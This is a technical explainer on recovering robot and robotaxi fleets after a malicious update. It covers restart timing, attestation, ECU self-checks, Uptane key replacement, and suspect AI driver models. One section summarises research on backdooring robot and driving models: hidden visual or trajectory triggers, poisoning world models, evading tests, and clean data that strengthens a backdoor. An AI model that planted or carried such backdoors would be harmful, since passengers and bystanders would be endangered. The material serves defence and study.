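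By the time an attacker can reach the computer over a network, the next restart is already set on a timer that the computer can no longer change. Access returns in the reverse of the order usually used for an office network. The safety controller can write to the motors before anyone outside can read even a status report, and the timer is set, which is a privileged action, before the main controller may move anything.

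### The three conditions for a safe restart time

The calculation in step 3 depends on reachability, the set of states a machine can reach from its current state. Reach(x, C, ≤ T) is the set of states the machine can reach from state x within T seconds under controller C, and Reach(x, C, = T) is the set of states it can be in after exactly T seconds. UC is the untrusted controller and SC is the safety controller. Because nobody can predict what an attacker will do, the calculation for UC covers every command the motors can physically carry out.

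The designer also needs two sets of states. S contains the states that break none of the machine's limits, such as "the rotor is above the table". R, the recoverable region, is a smaller set. If the safety controller takes over anywhere inside R, the machine never breaks a limit afterwards. To find R, Abdi and colleagues approximate the machine with linear equations, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x lists its positions and speeds and u its motor commands. The safety controller follows the rule u = Kx. An optimisation program chooses K and a matrix P so that xᵀPx keeps falling while the safety controller is in charge. The states where xᵀPx is below 1 form an ellipsoid inside the limits, and a machine that starts in it under the safety controller stays in it.

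Let δ be the time until the next restart, r the time the reboot takes, and α some period after the reboot. Theorem 3 in the paper says that a restart after δ seconds is safe if three conditions hold:

1. Hostile control can't break a limit before the reboot has finished: Reach(x, UC, ≤ δ + r) ⊆ S.
2. Wherever hostile control has left the machine at that moment, the safety controller can run it for the next α seconds without breaking a limit: Reach(Y, SC, ≤ α) ⊆ S, where Y = Reach(x, UC, = δ + r).
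3. After those α seconds the machine is in the recoverable region: Reach(Y, SC, = α) ⊆ R.

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely within". Together the conditions cover all future time, because once the machine is in R, the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The conditions include the reboot time because, while the computer restarts, the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received, which may have come from the attacker.

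The program tests a candidate value of δ, lengthens it if the conditions hold and shortens it if they fail. It then subtracts the calculation time. Nesti and colleagues warn that reachability analysis can demand too much memory and processing for a real-time system and scales badly with the number of variables, so a method that works for a heater or a small cart may not work for a whole car.

### A cart and a shelf

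Suppose a warehouse cart is standing still 2 metres from a shelf and can accelerate and brake at 1 metre per second squared. In the worst case, an attacker drives it straight at the shelf at full acceleration. After t seconds it is moving at t metres per second and has covered t²/2 metres. Braking to a stop takes another t²/2 metres, so the cart travels t² metres in all. To avoid a collision, t² must be at most 2, so braking must start within 1.41 seconds.

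If the computer takes 0.5 seconds to reboot and the motor holds its last command throughout, the outside connections can stay open for only 0.91 seconds. The first condition alone would allow 2 seconds of hostile control, but by then the cart would be touching the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second. The second condition requires an earlier restart because it accounts for the braking distance.

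The window shrinks quickly if the cart is rolling towards the shelf or standing closer to it. At 1 metre per second towards the shelf, the limit falls to 0.58 seconds, leaving a window of 0.08 seconds. The safety controller would do better to stop the cart first, which takes one second and half a metre and leaves a window of 0.72 seconds. If the cart is standing 25 centimetres or less from the shelf, there is no window, and the safety controller has to back it away before anyone can connect to it.

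These windows are too short for repairs. Suppose the cart needs 100 megabytes of clean software over a link that carries 50 megabits per second. The download takes 16 seconds, which spans 18 windows of 0.91 seconds, and the hostile software could set the cart moving again in any of them.

Isolating the drive motor removes the limit. If someone opens a switch that cuts power to the motor, and the cart stands on a level floor with its brakes on, no command can move it. Because the cart can only stay where it is, all three conditions hold for any restart time, and technicians can leave the connections open for hours. This works only if software can't close the switch again and nothing else on the cart, such as a powered lift, can hurt anyone.

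### What the experiments found

Abdi and colleagues calculated the safe window for a model helicopter on a test stand, with two motors and three directions of movement, and for a warehouse heating and cooling system that has to keep a room between 20 and 30 °C. The longest safe window was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds, about an hour and three-quarters, for the warehouse. The helicopter's window was shorter when it was already descending. In some positions, it had not yet hit anything, but its motors were too weak to prevent a crash.

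They also calculated how much of the time the main controller would be running, rather than rebooting or waiting while the safety controller worked. The averages, weighted towards the states in which each system would normally operate, were 64.3% for the helicopter and 99.9% for the warehouse. The helicopter figure uses a measured reboot time of 0.39 seconds, while the warehouse figure assumes 10 seconds.

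The team then attacked the real helicopter rig and a simulated warehouse connected to the real control board. On the helicopter, they shut down the main controller, fed it false sensor values, and finally switched off the fans as soon as each secure interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but under the last attack it made no progress towards its destination because the safety controller spent each cycle undoing the damage. In the warehouse, an attacker who turned on both heaters when it was 45 °C outside could not heat the room above 30 °C before the restart.

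After a compromised update, the main controller is the suspect program, so the availability figures, such as the 64.3%, measure how much of the time the attacker's code runs. The restarts stop that code from crashing the helicopter, but it could still copy data or try to infect other machines while it runs.

The cart calculation suggests how this would apply to road vehicles. If a vehicle has d metres of room and can accelerate and brake equally at a, hostile control can last at most √(d/a) seconds. A car in a motorway lane has roughly a metre between its side and the lane line, and hard steering can move it sideways at about 5 metres per second squared. That leaves about 0.45 seconds, barely longer than the helicopter board takes to reboot. Restarting a moving car's only controller is therefore a poor plan, and the car needs a second controller that is already running, like the one on the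 rover. Restarts suit slow or stationary machines.

### If the update has replaced the stored software

Abdi and colleagues assume that the stored image, the copy of the software that the computer loads when it starts, may contain bugs but nothing malicious, and that nobody can alter it while the machine runs. The guarantee depends on these assumptions. A fleet that takes over-the-air updates must be able to rewrite its stored software, so a compromised update may have replaced that image.

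In that case the restart reloads the attacker's code. Turning off the network doesn't help, because the code is already on the machine. The safety controller's program may be the attacker's too, and it can send the timer any restart time. The timer would keep restarting the machine into the same malware.

The restart-based design can survive a compromised update if the manufacturer splits the software between two kinds of storage. The operating system, the safety controller and the restart-time program would sit in storage that the update system can't write to, and every restart would begin there. The much larger AI driver could stay in rewritable storage and load only after the restart timer has been set. Abdi and colleagues already allow for a main controller that becomes malicious as soon as the secure interval ends, so their safety guarantee would still hold if the AI driver was malicious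 from the start.

The drawback is that nobody could fix a bug in the protected part remotely, as with brake controllers that only workshops can update. *CyFence* (2025) proposes a similar design, in which a backup controller has no connection that an attacker could use to reach it, but notes that this is harder in complex systems whose tasks need frequent updates.

Restoring clean programs isn't enough if the attacker's data survives the restart. Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Without Boundaries*, tested this on NASA flight software running in a spacecraft simulator. Their malicious component saved data, forced the processor to reset, then read the data back and carried on without any further command. A warehouse robot also keeps data between restarts, such as its maps, sensor calibration and speed limits. A protected safety controller should read its limits from protected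 storage and treat all other saved data as suspect.

Abdi and colleagues also assume that sensor readings are correct when they arrive, although attackers can falsify them inside the computer. Many lidars and cameras have their own small computers, and an update might reach those as well. If a compromised lidar reported the shelf at 4 metres instead of 2, the cart's program would allow 2 seconds of hostile control, and the cart would hit the real shelf at 2 metres per second just as the reboot finished.

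The best-known attack of this kind was Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them to the operators while driving the centrifuges to destructive speeds, according to *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of resilience in machines and industrial plants. Bulusu also points out that Simplex doesn't address false sensor data or timing faults.

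One paper in the survey by Lu and colleagues shows that an algorithm can reconstruct the state of a machine with known linear dynamics when fewer than half of its sensors are wrong, for example two out of five. However, a single update could corrupt every sensor of the same model at once, so sensors count as independent only if they get their software by different routes.

If no sensor can be trusted, the machine can estimate its position from its last known position and the commands it has sent since. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) reports that a drone can recover this way, and lands closer to the middle of its target area if it still has some sensors it can trust. But errors build up, so the method suits a quick landing better than a long drive to a depot. It also needs a known position from before the attack. A drone that installed the malicious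 update on the ground and then took off doesn't have one, unless someone measured its launch point independently.

The most plausible assumption is that the hardware timer can be trusted. In the prototype, the timer is a cheap, separate microcontroller connected to the main computer by one data link and a wire to the computer's reset pin. An update would have to reprogram that chip to stop the restarts, so the manufacturer should give it no remote update path. A maximum delay built into the chip would also prevent a malicious program from postponing the restart for a year.

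### Newer designs

Timed restarts have the advantage of not depending on anyone noticing the attack. Romagnoli, Krogh and Sinopoli (2018) kept this advantage in *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets*. They calculated how long a simulated quadrotor could fly its mission before it had to reload its software, and how long the safety controller would then need to bring it back to a safe state. Like Abdi and colleagues, they assumed that a trusted copy of the software was available to reload.

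Some newer designs avoid the full restart but need a detector to trigger them. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) divides the software of a drone or rover into sections and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a detector reports an attack on a section, its imitation takes over and the vehicle continues its mission. In simulated attacks, the vehicles ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations, compared with 48.2 metres when the system replaced the attacked section with fixed default values. That is a good result against an intruder who exploits a memory bug, but *Chameleon* assumes honest developers, trustworthy firmware and an attacker without full administrator rights. A compromised update could replace both the detector and the imitations. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) restarts single tasks as long as the controller can tolerate a few missed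 deadlines, and it also relies on a detector.

Running spare copies of the controller has a similar weakness, because if they all install the same compromised update, they all contain the same malicious code. Bulusu describes one such design, YOLO, which resets each of several controllers about every 100 milliseconds and passes control between them so that one is always freshly started. Another, BFT++, gives a backup controller the same inputs slightly later, so that the backup can discard an input that has just crashed the main controller. A spare is more useful after a compromised update if it runs older software or comes from another supplier.

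A compromised update can also hit several parts of a machine at the same moment, such as the drive, the steering and a robot's arm. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied how much recovery time each part can have when they all share one safety margin. They give the whole system a safety score that must not fall below zero and that normally stays above some margin c. Each part has a criticality index ρ, a negative number that bounds how fast hostile commands to that part can lower the score. If T is the time a part takes to recover, the system stays safe if

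ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … + ρₙTₙ + c ≥ 0,

whatever the order or overlap of the attacks, as long as the attacker compromises each part only once before they have all recovered.

Badr and Al Maruf tested a refined version on a simulation of three connected heated rooms with a margin of 5. The worst-case losses for the three rooms were 1.80, 1.80 and 1.25, a total of 4.85, and the average temperature stayed within its limits in every attack they tried. When they raised the recovery times by roughly a quarter to two-fifths and attacked all three rooms at once, the temperature fell below the limit. The simulated rooms heat and cool far faster than real ones, so the recovery times don't transfer to real buildings. But the inequality shows why testing the recovery of each ECU separately isn't enough, since three recovery times that are each safe alone may together use up more than the margin. The work covers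 attacks on actuator commands and leaves attacks on sensors to future work.

All of these methods try to remove the attacker or at least interrupt the attack. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the attacker is still there during the recovery. It models a manufacturing system as a set of states linked by events, and the attacker can switch on certain actuators that the controller has switched off. After detecting an attack, the controller steers the system to a group of states in which switching on those actuators has no effect. The route must avoid every state in which the attack could work again, even if events that the controller can't prevent occur on the way.

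The cart with its drive motor isolated and a landed drone with its battery disconnected are both in a state of this kind. A car on the road is harder to bring to such a state because it needs its brakes and steering all the way to the kerb, and an attacker who can command them can interfere at any point along the route. Oliveira and colleagues also assume that the controller choosing the route has not been compromised. After a compromised update, that controller would have to be out of the update's reach.

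## Checking which machines and AI models can be trusted

Once the machines have stopped safely, the operator has to find out which ones the attacker changed. A robotaxi's routine reports, or telemetry, include its software versions, so the fleet server could list within minutes every car that reports the compromised version. That list could miss compromised cars, because an attacker who controls the software that writes the reports can make a car report last month's version number. A reported fault is still worth following up, but a report that all is well is almost worthless as evidence because a compromised car can send it too.

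### Secure boot and remote attestation

Many vehicles check their software at startup using secure boot, in which a small program in read-only memory verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. Dafoe, Siy and colleagues report in *Hardware-assisted Runtime In-vehicle ECU Firmware Self-attestation and Self-repair* that the car industry uses secure boot widely. But Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026) point out in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* that electronic control units (ECUs) typically have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, so checking the signature on all their software is impractical.

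Secure boot blocks unsigned software, but not a compromised update with the manufacturer's genuine signature. The operator therefore needs to find out which signed version each electronic control unit (ECU) holds and compare it with a list that excludes the malicious version.

Remote attestation does this. It is a procedure by which a computer proves to a distant checker which software it holds or runs. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. For a parked car, it could work like this:

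1. A checking computer sends the car a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected component in the car measures each program, usually by computing a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
3. The component signs the fingerprints together with the random number, using a key that the car's other software can't read.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and the number, then compares the fingerprints with reference values for known-good software.
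5. It passes the result to whatever system decides what the car may do.

The random number stops the car from replaying an answer it recorded before the attack. The fingerprints may still be old, because the car may have computed them when it last started. Birkholz and colleagues also note that a device's software can change immediately after it answers. An operator can get more recent fingerprints by restarting a parked car just before the check, after investigators have copied its memory.

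A car can contain up to 150 electronic control units (ECUs), few with their own outside connection. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in a large router, where a main module collects signed evidence from the other modules and forwards it. A car's main computer could do the same for its ECUs. If each ECU signs with its own protected key, a compromised main computer can withhold the brake ECU's evidence but can't forge it.

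The computer that does the checking has to be clean too. If the check runs on the fleet server that the attacker entered, the attacker could add the malicious version's fingerprint to the reference list. The check should run on a separate machine, using reference values from build records that the attacker could not have edited.

### What the root of trust must guarantee

Attestation depends on a root of trust, the component that takes the first measurement. No other part of the machine checks this component, so the operator has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

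The root of trust, like a protected safety controller, must be out of the update system's reach. It has to measure each program before that program runs, because a running program could tamper with its own measurement. It must also keep its signing key away from the main software. Each machine needs a different key, because if delivery robots shared one, an infected robot could forward its challenge to a clean robot and return that robot's answer as its own.

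A machine without such hardware can't prove remotely that it can be trusted. A technician can instead read its storage chip with separate equipment and compare the contents with the known-good image, a pre-compromise copy of the software that the operator has independently verified. Uptane recommends manual updates after software-signing keys are stolen because, without trusted hardware, it is difficult to ensure that a remote update has securely reached a compromised ECU.

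### The arithmetic of spot checks

An ECU that is busy controlling the brakes has little time to check all its software, but it can check a random sample. Suppose the software consists of many equal blocks and the attacker has altered a fraction f of them. One randomly chosen block misses the alteration with probability 1 − f, and c independent choices all miss it with probability (1 − f)^c. The chance of detecting the alteration is therefore

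P = 1 − (1 − f)^c.

If the attacker altered 1% of the blocks and the ECU samples 300, the chance of missing every altered block is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the ECU has about a 95% chance of detecting the change. This chance doesn't depend on file size, so with 1% altered, 300 samples work as well for a 5-gigabyte AI model as for a 20-megabyte brake program.

Small alterations are much harder to find. A 20-megabyte program has 5,000 blocks of 4 kilobytes each. If the attacker changed one of them, perhaps to raise a speed limit, a round of 300 samples would find it only about 6% of the time, and it would take about 50 rounds to reach 95%. Spot checks can therefore reveal that a machine is compromised, but passing one round is weak evidence that it is clean.

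### A self-checking ECU

In self-attestation, a protected part of the ECU checks the rest and no distant computer is involved. The design by Dafoe, Siy and colleagues, called FSAVER, uses two pieces of hardware that many ECUs already contain. One is a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the main software can't read or alter. The other is the flash controller, a small separate processor that manages the ECU's storage. FSAVER works as follows:

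1. When an update arrives, the car's gateway computer verifies the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a tag for each block of the new software, using a key that only the protected areas of the car's computers hold.
2. At regular intervals, the protected program picks random blocks and challenges the main software to prove that they are intact.
3. The main software computes a short proof from the blocks and their tags, and the protected program verifies it.
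4. If the proof is valid, the protected program writes a one-time code to an agreed place in storage.
5. The flash controller computes the same code independently. If the code in storage is wrong or missing when its timer runs out, it restores the previous software.

Malware can't get around the check by blocking the messages, because the flash controller treats a missing code as a failure. Restoration is quick because flash memory writes new data to a new location and leaves the old data in place until it needs the space. FSAVER keeps the previous version from being erased and records where it is.

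With 100 blocks per round and 1% of the software altered, Dafoe and colleagues calculate a 99.3% chance of detection within five rounds. They measured speeds of 28.5 kibibytes per second for computing a proof and 15.4 for verifying it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. At those rates, a round of 300 four-kilobyte blocks would take about two minutes. Checking all 5,000 blocks of the 20-megabyte program would take a little over half an hour, less time than the 50 random rounds needed to be 95% sure of finding one altered block. A car can stay parked for half an hour, so an operator who wants to clear it should check every block.

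The team used a separate board to measure how fast the flash controller could restore its record of where the old software is. The speed corresponds to 836 mebibytes of software per second, so 20 megabytes would take a fraction of a second. The team tested the parts separately on a bench and did not drive a car with the system in it.

FSAVER defends well against someone who writes malware to an ECU through the car's internal network, for example with a diagnostic tool. It would do little against a compromised update with a genuine signature, because the gateway would verify the signature and tag the malicious software, which would then pass every check. Two such updates in a row could also destroy the last clean copy, because the ECU discards the older version once the current one has passed its check and a new one is about to arrive.

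FSAVER also assumes that any malware in working memory is in storage too, so it could miss malware that exists only in working memory. It cannot reliably report a failed check to the rest of the car, because the malware may control the ECU's network connection. In DACER, the later design by Dafoe, Chen and Chen, ECUs check one another's results.

### What version records can show

Under Uptane, each car sends the server a signed list of its installed software. The server verifies the signatures, stores the list in an inventory database and records which software it chose to send next. Uptane recommends that this automated process be able to read and add records but not change or delete them. With those limits, an intruder who took over the process could add false entries but couldn't remove the entry that shows which cars received the malicious package.

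Investigators can also look for odd patterns, such as an ECU that reports a version nobody released for it. Uptane suggests this as a way to detect stolen ECU keys, but warns that an attacker with the keys can also send fraudulent version reports. For example, the attacker could install malware on a brake ECU and sign a report that lists the old software, and the server would accept it.

The number of cars affected depends partly on the type of key. Some ECUs use a symmetric key, where the same secret both signs and verifies a report, so the operator has to keep a copy. An intruder who takes the copies can forge reports from every car that uses such keys. An attacker may not need to steal a key if malware on the ECU can use it.

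A record that a car fetched the package is enough to suspect the car, but the absence of a record isn't enough to clear it. Records that the attacker couldn't reach are more useful. If the mobile network's logs show that a car downloaded two gigabytes on a night when the server lists no update, that car needs inspecting, whatever version it reports.

### The AI driver behind a matching fingerprint

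A trained model is largely a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If an attacker altered the weights after the company released the model, the file's fingerprint won't match the release record and the operator can reject it. But if the attacker poisoned the training data or supplied a malicious pretrained component, the company would have fingerprinted and signed the harmful model, so a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model is harmless.

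Driving tests may not reveal the problem either, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. Researchers have built such models, mostly in simulation, to see how hard the backdoors are to detect.

*BadVLA* (2025) attacked models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce the movements of a robot arm. The attacker first trains the part that processes images, so that a picture containing the trigger produces a very different internal representation. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data only, so the model has no sensible response to the trigger. When the trigger was a small block of pixels, the model completed 95% to 97% of simulated tasks without the block, about the same as the original model, and none with it. Using a red mug as the trigger worked nearly as well. The arm began each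 movement normally and then drifted off course, so a short test might have missed the failure even with the trigger in view.

A company can also acquire a backdoor by buying a model that already contains one. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) poisoned a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after each action. The victim then used the poisoned model to train a controller on entirely clean data. A simulated walking figure scored 961 with this controller and 958 with one built on a clean world model, but the score with the poisoned model fell to 42 when a red patch appeared in the camera image. The figure's behaviour returned to normal once the patch had gone, so an investigator who replayed such an incident without the patch would see a healthy machine. For a four-legged walker, however, poisoning lowered the score without the patch from 697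 to 519, which a developer with a clean model for comparison would probably notice.

Research on road vehicles supports the same conclusion. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a driving model so that a trigger made it leave a rider out of the future video frames it predicted. The planning component then continued forward when it should have yielded. The experiment measured planned paths, not collisions. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the path that one or more nearby cars drive. The attackers also trained the model to ignore paths that differ from the trigger, so testers are less likely to discover the backdoor by accident on a test track.

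*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls deliberate backdoors in driving systems that combine vision and language "a largely unexplored territory". These experiments show that good performance on ordinary tests is not enough to rule out tampering in a model that an attacker had the chance to change. None of them shows that someone could plant a working backdoor in a commercial robotaxi.

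### Watching for a trigger

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a robot's model during operation. The detector is trained on runs without a trigger, and it makes two checks each time the model generates the robot's next movements. The first tests whether the internal representation of the input resembles those from normal runs. The second tests whether the representation changes in the usual way from one layer of the model to the next. Either check can raise an alarm.

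The researchers trained the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others, using three attacks:

| Attack | What the trigger does | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | Redirects the arm to the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% |

Four older backdoor detectors, originally built for other kinds of models and adapted for this one, each caught 6% or less of the GoBA and DropVLA runs. In a small test of two tasks on a real robot arm, *TMT* also caught every GoBA run, with no false alarms.

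These are strong results for a new problem, but the second check depends on the detector having already caught the attack during a familiar task. The detector uses that earlier detection to select the one layer transition that the check watches. On new tasks, the first check alone caught only 15.2% of DropVLA runs. At the GoBA false alarm rate, a thousand robots that each do 20 tasks a day would produce about 1,700 false alarms a day. Above all, *TMT* detects a backdoor when a trigger activates it, so it can't show that a model behaving normally has no backdoor. It is better suited to monitoring robots that have returned to work than to deciding which ones may return.

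### Why more clean data may not cure a model

An operator may want to keep a suspect model and train it further on clean data to overwrite any backdoor. In the *BadVLA* experiments, further training on other tasks restored good normal performance on those tasks, but the attack's success score still averaged between 91% and 98%. Riaño and colleagues found that a moderate amount of clean training did not remove the triggered failure, and that training long enough to remove it badly damaged normal control.

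*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports the same dilemma in models that describe images and answer questions about them. After clean training, five of six attacks on one model still succeeded more than 83% of the time. On another model, clean training cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's normal score fell from about 84 to 9. The paper's repair removes the internal directions that the backdoor uses. It kept normal performance in most settings, so it is worth testing on robot models.

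*TMT* also includes a repair, which trains a copy of the compromised model to respond to images with the trigger as the original responds to the same scenes without it. With the trigger present, success on the original tasks rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%. But the operator has to know the trigger to make the paired images, and that may be the hardest thing to find out after a real attack.

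Mixing clean examples into a poisoned training set can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training set, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

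They suggest an explanation. In the poisoned set, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can attribute the unusual behaviour to either. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the likelier cause. In their simplified formula, the share of the behaviour that the model shows when it meets the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + qN)).

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants k and a represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the trigger and to the task, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of k = 1,500 and a = 50, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated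 clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, this share rose to 60.5%.

For a robotaxi company, the closest equivalent would be adding clean video of the same streets to a dataset that contains poisoned video. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and the classifier, not driving models, and used poison they had made themselves. They also cite earlier experiments in which clean data weakened a poison. So the effect of adding clean data is hard to predict, and testing the suspicious examples on their own may find nothing wrong. It is safer to discard the model and go back to weights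 and training data from before the attacker's earliest known access.

### Maps and data from the compromised period

Compromised cars can also contaminate the sensor recordings a company uses for training and the observations it uses for shared maps. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, lists control of the data pipeline during collection as one way to poison a model, and warns that poisoned lidar data can make a model misclassify objects on the road. An attacker who controls the cars can make them record false data without having to intercept anything.

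The operator should set aside everything that any suspect car uploaded since the earliest possible date of the compromise. It also has to find out which models were trained on that data, including models that were never part of the malicious update. This is possible only if the operator kept a record of which car supplied each recording and which recordings were used to train each model.

If the company can't discard all the suspect data, it may be able to calculate a limit on the damage that data could do. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates how far poisoned examples could shift a model's output, whatever values the attacker chose within a set limit. The researchers tested the method on a small network that predicts a car's steering angle from an image. After training it on five driving videos, they retrained its final layers on a sixth, filmed in difficult light, and assumed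 that some of that video's steering labels could be false. The guaranteed limit on the error grew with the number of possibly poisoned examples. The method is most useful when few examples are suspect, but a compromised update could make thousands of hours of video suspect at once.

Maps are easier to repair because people can read them. The operator can compare the current map with a copy from before the compromise and list every difference, such as a missing stop line or a higher speed limit. Someone can then check each change against a source other than the suspect cars.

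### Sorting the fleet

Birkholz and colleagues assume a device is not compliant until proven otherwise. For devices that can't be proven compliant, they suggest reduced access, removal from service or repair. In a fleet, every machine therefore starts as unknown, even if it seems to be working perfectly.

| Group | Evidence | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | All software that can affect movement matches known-good references in a fresh attestation or a technician's inspection; the AI driver and maps come from before the compromise or have passed a separate review; nothing contradicts this | Consider it for a return of access |
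| Suspect | Any one warning sign, such as a record of the malicious package, a fingerprint that doesn't match, unexplained behaviour or contact with an infected machine | Keep it isolated and reinstall its software |
| Unknown | No answer, no trusted hardware, or nothing except its own reports | Restrict it like a suspect machine and send someone to inspect it |

A single warning sign makes a machine suspect, but a machine is cleared only when it has all the evidence in the first row. Cars that an intruder had hidden from the server's list of recipients would therefore stay unknown until they passed attestation or inspection.

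The operator should grade the AI driver separately from the ECUs. Cars running the same version of the AI driver have the same weights, so one decision covers all of them, but a technician or an attestation server has to check the ECUs car by car. A car might have uncompromised brakes and steering but an AI driver that nobody can verify. If such a car has a steering wheel and pedals, a person could drive it to the depot with the AI driver disconnected.

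A cleared machine becomes unknown again after contact with a suspect machine or with the update channel that carried the attack.

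## Replacing stolen keys and reopening the update channel

After sorting its cars, an operator may know which ones need clean software but be unable to send it safely. The attacker may hold keys that the cars accept, and the cars may refuse the clean software because its version number is lower than the malicious one's. Uptane publishes engineering guidance on both problems for car manufacturers, and a robotaxi company that runs its own update system would have to take the same steps.

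### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane splits the update server into two repositories. The Image repository holds the software packages, called images, and people add new ones perhaps every two weeks or every month. The Director repository is automated. It selects what each car installs next and signs those instructions on demand. An ECU that performs full verification installs an image only if both repositories list it with the same length and hash.

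Each repository has four roles, and each role signs one kind of file with its own keys. An online key is stored on the server, where an automated process can use it at any time. An offline key is stored somewhere the server can't reach, such as on a USB stick in a safe deposit box. The table uses the example numbers from Uptane's guidance.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Keys on the Director | Keys on the Image repository |
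|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles | Offline, 5 of 8 must sign | Offline, 5 of 8 must sign |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image | One online key | Offline, 3 of 4 must sign |
| Snapshot | The version number of every Targets file | One online key | 1 of 2, online or offline |
| Timestamp | The version number of the latest Snapshot file | One online key | 1 of 2, online or offline |

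If signing requires five of the eight Root keys, a thief who has copied four can't sign anything, while the company still has all eight and can replace the stolen ones. If four keys are destroyed, however, the company can no longer sign. Extra keys wouldn't protect the Director's online roles, because an intruder on the server could use all of them.

To replace any role's key, the Root administrators sign a new Root file. The Update Framework, the general-purpose system Uptane is built on, requires signatures from a threshold of the old Root keys and a threshold of the new ones. The new file's version number must be exactly one higher than the previous file's. A car that spent a year in storage downloads every Root file it missed and checks each against the one before. If an attacker had five of the eight Root keys, they could sign a Root file that lists only their own keys. Cars that accepted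 it would reject the manufacturer's files, and only a technician could recover the cars.

A car keeps trusting a revoked key until it receives the new Root file. In Uptane's examples, a Root file expires after a year and the Director's other files after a day. An attacker with the Director's online keys can sign fresh files every day. If they also control the car's connection, they can withhold the new Root file until the old one expires, which could be up to a year. The operator should confirm by attestation or inspection that each car has the new file.

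### Recovery from four kinds of theft

| What the attacker has | Who replaces the keys | What comes from the offline backup | Which cars need a manual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Director's online keys | The manufacturer's Root administrators | The inventory database, if the intruder altered it | All, as a recommendation |
| A supplier's signing key | The supplier, with the manufacturer's approval | Usually nothing, because the supplier sends new files | Those with that supplier's software |
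| The manufacturer's Image repository keys | The manufacturer's Root administrators | All images and their signed files | All |
| ECU keys | The manufacturer, at the car | Nothing | Those whose keys the attacker may have |

Uptane assumes that an intruder on the Director has copied its online keys but not the offline Root keys. ECUs that do full verification can receive the new keys over the air, but Uptane still recommends bringing the cars in, partly to inspect them for safety. A backup of the inventory database from before the break-in lacks the entries that show which cars received the malicious package, so the operator should restore it on a new server and keep the old database as evidence.

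A break-in at the Director can also expose the operator's copies of symmetric ECU keys. Uptane suggests keeping these copies on a separate key server, which the Director can use only to check the signature on an ECU's report or to encrypt an image for a particular ECU.

A taxi company that buys its cars may run its own Director. Uptane expects that full-verification ECUs will commonly need approval from both the manufacturer's Image repository and the taxi company's Director. An intruder who controlled that Director could then tell the cars to install a harmful combination of genuine images. The alternative also requires approval from a Director that the manufacturer runs. An intruder would then need to control both Directors, but the repair would have to wait until the two companies agreed on what to install.

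A thief with a supplier's key can sign malicious brake software, but to install it on vehicles, the thief must also get it published on the Image repository and selected by the Director. To recover, the supplier creates new keys and signs its files again. The manufacturer then uses its Targets role, which vouches for the supplier, to sign a list containing the new keys. Uptane advises verifying suppliers' public keys by a separate route, such as a telephone call or certified mail. This is especially important after a theft, because the thief may also be reading the supplier's email.

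Theft of the manufacturer's own Image repository keys is the most serious case, since the thief may be able to attack every car. The Root administrators replace the keys for every affected role, and the manufacturer restores the repository from an offline backup. Uptane advises regularly copying every file and its hash to a separate offline system. The backup has to predate the intrusion, so if the attacker had access for six months, the newest trustworthy copy lacks six months of safety fixes, which engineers have to review before adding them back.

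Replacing keys doesn't remove a malicious image that the company signed through its normal process, for example after an attacker inserted code at a supplier. The administrators have to leave that image out of the new Targets file, or they will approve it again when they sign the file with the new keys.

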